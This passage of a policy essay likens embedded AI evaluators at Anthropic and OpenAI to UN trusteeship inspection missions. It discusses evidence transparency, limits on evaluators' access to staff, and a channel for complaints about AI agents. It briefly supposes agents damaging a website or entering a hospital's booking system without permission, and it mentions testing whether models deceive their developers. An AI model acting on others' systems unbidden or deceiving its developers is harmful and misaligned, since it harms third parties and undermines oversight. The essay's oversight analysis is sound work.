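Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, so outside scientists need to see the evidence and judge it for themselves. They also need the evidence to tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one. By this standard, a conclusion without most of its evidence is a poor substitute for a full report, even if METR is right.

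The companies have a stronger case for secrecy than most trustees had. Anyone living near a school in Tanganyika could see its condition, whereas a competitor that learned how Anthropic trains its models could save months of work and possibly speed up the development that worries METR. But this does not explain why Anthropic should have the final say on its own redactions, since someone outside the company could read the disputed passage and decide whether it was a trade secret.

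Transluce's arrangement is only a partial answer, because the committee that receives its full findings belongs to a Foundation whose board largely overlaps with OpenAI's. Transluce's published terms do not mention a duty for OpenAI to respond publicly to the findings, and the account by 春夏冬 does not mention one for Anthropic.

### Whom inspectors meet

People in a trust territory could give a visiting mission petitions and tell it what the trustee's annual report left out, even if they had never heard of the report. Evaluators embedded in AI companies mainly study models, records and staff. They can find out how an AI agent behaved during a test, but their arrangements with the companies do not include meetings with people the agent has affected, such as those whose website it damaged.

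Employees know much that outsiders don't, so an evaluator who can talk to them freely may learn more about a company than a visiting mission could about a territory. OpenAI's rules make this difficult. If an employee who is not on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under a similar rule, a visiting mission would have had to tell the district officer before listening to a villager, and the private interviews in Samoa would have been worth little.

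Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as explaining that it may disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm. Checking a rumour before publishing it is good practice, but that doesn't require the company's confirmation.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

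### Could inspectors also receive complaints?

Unlike an outside complaints office, an inspector inside an AI company could help people who cannot tell whose agent harmed them. If a hospital found that an unknown program had entered its booking system, it could send the inspector the time of the intrusion and the network address. The inspector could compare these with the records of the company's agents and tell the hospital whether one of them was responsible, without showing it the records.

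For this to work, evaluators would need a postal address and an inbox outside the company's systems, since METR's team at Anthropic works on company equipment. They would also need permission to search the relevant records and speak to the complainant. Customer data is off limits at Anthropic, so a customer who complained about a conversation with Claude would have to consent to its release. The company would have to answer the evaluators in writing by a fixed date, as the UN's 1956 rules required of trustees. The evaluators would also need to be free to tell the complainant what they had found.

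There are good reasons not to have evaluators handle complaints. They specialize in AI models and may be poor judges of a dispute about discrimination or a medical injury. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluation team could bring in other experts, as the UN once allowed a mission to do, but each would add to the cost and the risk of a leak.

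Confidentiality is a harder problem. A competitor could send a series of invented complaints and learn about a company's internal projects from the replies. Short answers would reduce this danger but leave honest complainants with little to use in court, and even a bare "yes, it was our agent" can reveal a secret test. Employees might also become more guarded if they thought the evaluator at the next desk was collecting evidence for a lawsuit.

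The number of complaints could also be a problem. If it matched the million appeals to Meta's Oversight Board, six evaluators reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need 347 days to read them all, with no time left for evaluations. Most of the complaints would probably concern closed accounts or wrong answers, which call for a customer service department rather than experts on whether AI models deceive their developers.

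These objections count against a general inbox for the public, but they are much weaker against a narrow channel for people with evidence that a company's AI has acted on their systems without permission. Few people will have such evidence, and inspectors have the access to check it. A separate office could receive the complaints, discard obvious fabrications and send the inspectors only the cases that require a search inside the company. The Trusteeship Council used its missions in much this way when it told them to follow up petitions that had already reached New York.
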